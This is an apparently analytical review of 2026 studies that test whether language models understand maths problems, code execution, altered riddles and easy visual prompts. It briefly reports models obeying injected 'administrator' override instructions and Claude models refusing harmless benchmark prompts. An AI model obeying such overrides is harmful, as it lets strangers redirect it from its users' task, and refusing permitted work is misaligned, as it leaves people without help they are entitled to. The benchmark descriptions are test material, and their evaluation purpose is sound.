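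This looks like strong evidence that the models turned phrases into calculations without understanding the situation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, that the models reasonably treated the detail as relevant because it was included in the problem. The altered problems from the original study weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting detail for each of 945 problems for the rerun. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of these details to be truly irrelevant.

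On all 945 problems, the drops were about as large as in 2024. On the 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The result was similar when Claude Opus did the filtering and kept 36% of the problems.

Ambiguity explains some of the original drop, but the filter may also have removed details that were not ambiguous. One rejected detail was that a later review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could change the total. Another was that the bags in a problem had held 8 kg each *last season*, which most readers would probably ignore. A filter that relies on language models may discard the details that mislead such models. Giving all 945 problems to people would show which details are ambiguous.

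### Graded changes to the same problems

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, at five levels each. Six of the changes preserve the correct answer, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable. After automated checks, 4,473 altered problems remained. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini, which newer models have since superseded.

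The table shows results for four of the changes. Except in the first row, the scores are accuracies weighted toward heavily altered problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
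| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Paraphrasing the problems did little harm to any model's performance, so the models didn't depend much on the exact wording. Adding irrelevant sentences hurt only GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that only particular models were easily distracted by them.

Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. The mildest suggested doing something else, and the strongest were written to look like an administrator's command to override the task. A model that obeys such a command may have a serious fault in how it decides whose instructions to follow, but this is little evidence about whether it understands the mathematics.

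The unanswerable problems are more relevant to understanding. The models flagged a missing necessary fact 92–95% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7–8% of the time. In the other cases, they usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the worst of the four at the original problems, flagged the impossible premise 47% of the time.

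This is excessive invariance, much like answering questions whose nouns are missing. The prompt told the models to give a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but with the same prompt they still objected when a fact was missing. The calculation is impossible when a fact is missing but still easy when the premise is absurd, so the models may have checked only whether they could calculate an answer, not whether the situation made sense. Golsefid tested no people, so we don't know how often people would also calculate an answer without objecting.

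### Programs with new inputs

Understanding a program should include knowing what it will do with inputs other than the ones in a textbook example. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested this in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* using CRUXEval, a public benchmark in which a model reads a short Python program and an input, then predicts the output. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. In a separate test, they kept the original inputs but renamed the variables, which doesn't affect what a program does.

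| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with every output right | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same score on the original inputs, but only Gemini's stayed high when the inputs changed. The original scores therefore didn't show which model could predict these programs' behavior more generally.

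GPT-5.2's mistakes were also concentrated in certain programs. If they had been scattered at random, it would have gotten the outputs for all ten new inputs right in only about 10% of programs (0.796¹⁰), but it did so in 56%. This fits the idea that it understood some programs and not others, but it could also mean that slips are more common in programs that are harder to trace.

Familiarity probably explains part of GPT-5.2's near-perfect original score. When the researchers changed the prompt to mention data types and possible errors, its accuracy fell from 99% to 76% on the original inputs, but only from 80% to 76% on the new ones. GPT-5.2 thus reached 99% only with the original program, input and prompt, as one would expect if it had memorized parts of the benchmark. Spiess and colleagues instead suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be more robust than GPT-5.2 because Nano is a compressed model.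 They used each model's default settings, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

A prompt can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Some new inputs make a program stop with an error. The original prompt called for an output value and didn't mention errors, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction about errors and one example, GPT-5.2 scored 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 49% to 98%. The models could hardly have learned all of Python's common errors from one example, so they must already have been able to predict most of them.

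OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so these figures don't describe the best current models. They do show that two leading models of the same period could differ sharply.

### Riddles without the trick

The clearest evidence that familiar wording can mislead models comes from riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles to remove the trick but keep the style. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. The altered version changes the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so there is nothing to explain.

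Nine models answered each riddle and each altered version ten times. The researchers also gave each of 100 adults three riddles and three altered versions, with no time limit. Any answer that logically solved the problem counted as correct.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
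| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memorization was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and had it continue the text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

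This is hard to explain as random error. It also doesn't show that the models couldn't answer literally, since they did so on about half of the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but was rarely misled, so a model can memorize a riddle and still read the altered version correctly.

The comparison with humans is imperfect because the researchers left out trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. They therefore compared models that had often learned the original riddles with people who hadn't. A better comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart. The Moses illusion suggests that some of them would also give the familiar answer. Another problem is that the models answered without extended reasoning, while people could take as long as they liked.

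Some of the altered questions are strange. One asks what you call a fly with wings, and the expected answer is "a fly". Someone asked this as a riddle might reasonably suspect a trick, though most people still managed the altered versions. This study's leading models are also now outdated, and its results don't show how newer models would do, especially with extended reasoning.

### Humanity's First Exam

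*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence about the models of late 2026. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that people should find easy, and 58% of them include an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models had no access to software or web search, which might have helped with some of the prompts.

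The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has a "seed" prompt and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or images, often with a different correct answer. The researchers chose them in several steps:

1. They wrote new seed prompts and kept those that made at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. The task also had to be easy to explain, require no expertise and make a failure seem absurd. This left 321 seeds.
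2. They wrote four variants of each seed and kept only variants that at least one of seven models had failed. They couldn't find enough variants for six seeds, which left 315 families.
3. Four people tried each seed. The researchers dropped the family if fewer than three of them solved it, leaving 251.
4. They removed families with ambiguous prompts, wrong answer keys or variants that changed the task, leaving 136, and cut one variant from each.

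The benchmark therefore collects known weak spots rather than sampling everyday questions. A model's error rate on it will probably be higher than on easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 main models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so nobody selected the prompts based on those models' failures.

#### Sixteen correct answers in 16 tries

Each model answered every prompt six times. The main measure estimates how often it would be right on all four prompts in a family, four times each, or 16 times out of 16. If a model got prompt $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

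$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. The fraction is 1 if all six answers are correct, but 5/15, or one third, if five are. A model that answers 23 of a family's 24 tries correctly therefore scores 33% for that family.

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure. The table includes those five and two others. The fourth column shows what the 16-try score would be if failing one prompt made a model no more likely to fail the others in the family.

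| Model | Single tries | Four of four tries, one prompt | Expected 16 of 16 if prompts are independent | Observed 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
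| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 7.7% | 18.6% |

Gemini 4 Carbon has a 93.8% chance of getting a prompt right four times out of four. If results on different prompts were independent, its chance of doing this for all four prompts in a family would be 0.938⁴ = 77.4%. If it always passed or failed a family as a whole, the chance would stay at 93.8%. The observed 80.5% is much closer to the figure for independence. Most of the drop from 95.6% therefore comes from requiring many correct answers in a row, which turns a small error rate into a large one. The variants weren't much harder than the seeds.

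Some scores were also lower because Claude models sometimes declined harmless prompts for safety reasons, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise Claude Fable 5.2's score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

#### Slips or missing capacities

Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its variants. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the prompt families with any mistakes had them all on a single prompt. A model that couldn't count objects at all would fail all four counting prompts, so this pattern is good evidence against a broad missing capacity.

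Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying capability rarely explains models' failures, because the leading models solved nearly every family at least once. But this measure is very lenient because it requires only one correct answer in 16 tries, and that answer can come from the easiest prompt in the family, so a model could fail one variant every time and still pass.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, would get at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%. Its few mistakes are therefore too consistent to be random, and trying again rarely helps. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, is less predictable. It would get at least one try right on 85.4% of prompts but all four right on only 60.9%. On average across models, consistent failures and inconsistent answers each account for about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure.

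Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In families that at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average. It would have accounted for 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three prompts had 11 failures combined.

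A prompt can contain a specific obstacle that stops many models, even though they have the general skill. One recurring obstacle is a partly hidden object, such as a key in a bunch. Errors in the reference answers could also make many models fail the same prompt, but when a language model checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

Someone who thinks models understand these tasks can argue that they usually pass the other variants, so the failures reflect a limit on performance rather than understanding. A skeptic can answer that a model with a fully general way of counting or tracking positions wouldn't have such gaps. The results fit both views, but they rule out the simplest version of each, that the best model's errors are just occasional carelessness or that the leading models lack these skills altogether.

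#### Vision, reasoning and familiar questions

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were close to correct, such as a count off by one.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Its failures on the mathematical and rule-following tasks mostly came from too little computation, since the same model could do them when it reasoned for longer. Its failures on images need another explanation, which may be that the model didn't receive or extract the necessary detail. In that case, reasoning for longer about the same faulty description wouldn't help.

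In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. That is a smaller share than in the riddle study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the riddle study used only altered riddles, while most of this benchmark tests other skills. Still, familiar wording can't explain most of the failures here. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed with it on 84% of cases.

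#### Did people do better?

People scored 90.8% on the seed prompts in the final benchmark, lower than the best models' single-try accuracy over all the prompts. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept prompts that some models had failed and most people had solved, which affected both figures. People's accuracy was 80.3% before the researchers removed the seeds that people found hard.

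We also don't know how people would do on the 16-try measure, since they answered each seed once and never saw the variants. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each try, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. But a person who had solved a problem once would probably solve it again, so the true figure could be much higher.

People and models differed more clearly in the types of mistakes they made. Before the final selection, people were most accurate on visual seeds (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). On the final seeds, models were less accurate on visual tasks (83%) than on mathematical and rule-following ones (98%). People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. So people seem to find many visual tasks easier than models do, but they don't do better on easy questions in general.

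The models are improving quickly even on questions chosen to expose their weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% on the 16-try measure, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%. Some other comparisons exaggerate the progress. GPT-5.5's score of 51.7%, for example, is low partly because the researchers used that model to find prompts that models would fail. They didn't use GPT-5.6 Sol for this, so the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Sol is better evidence of improvement.
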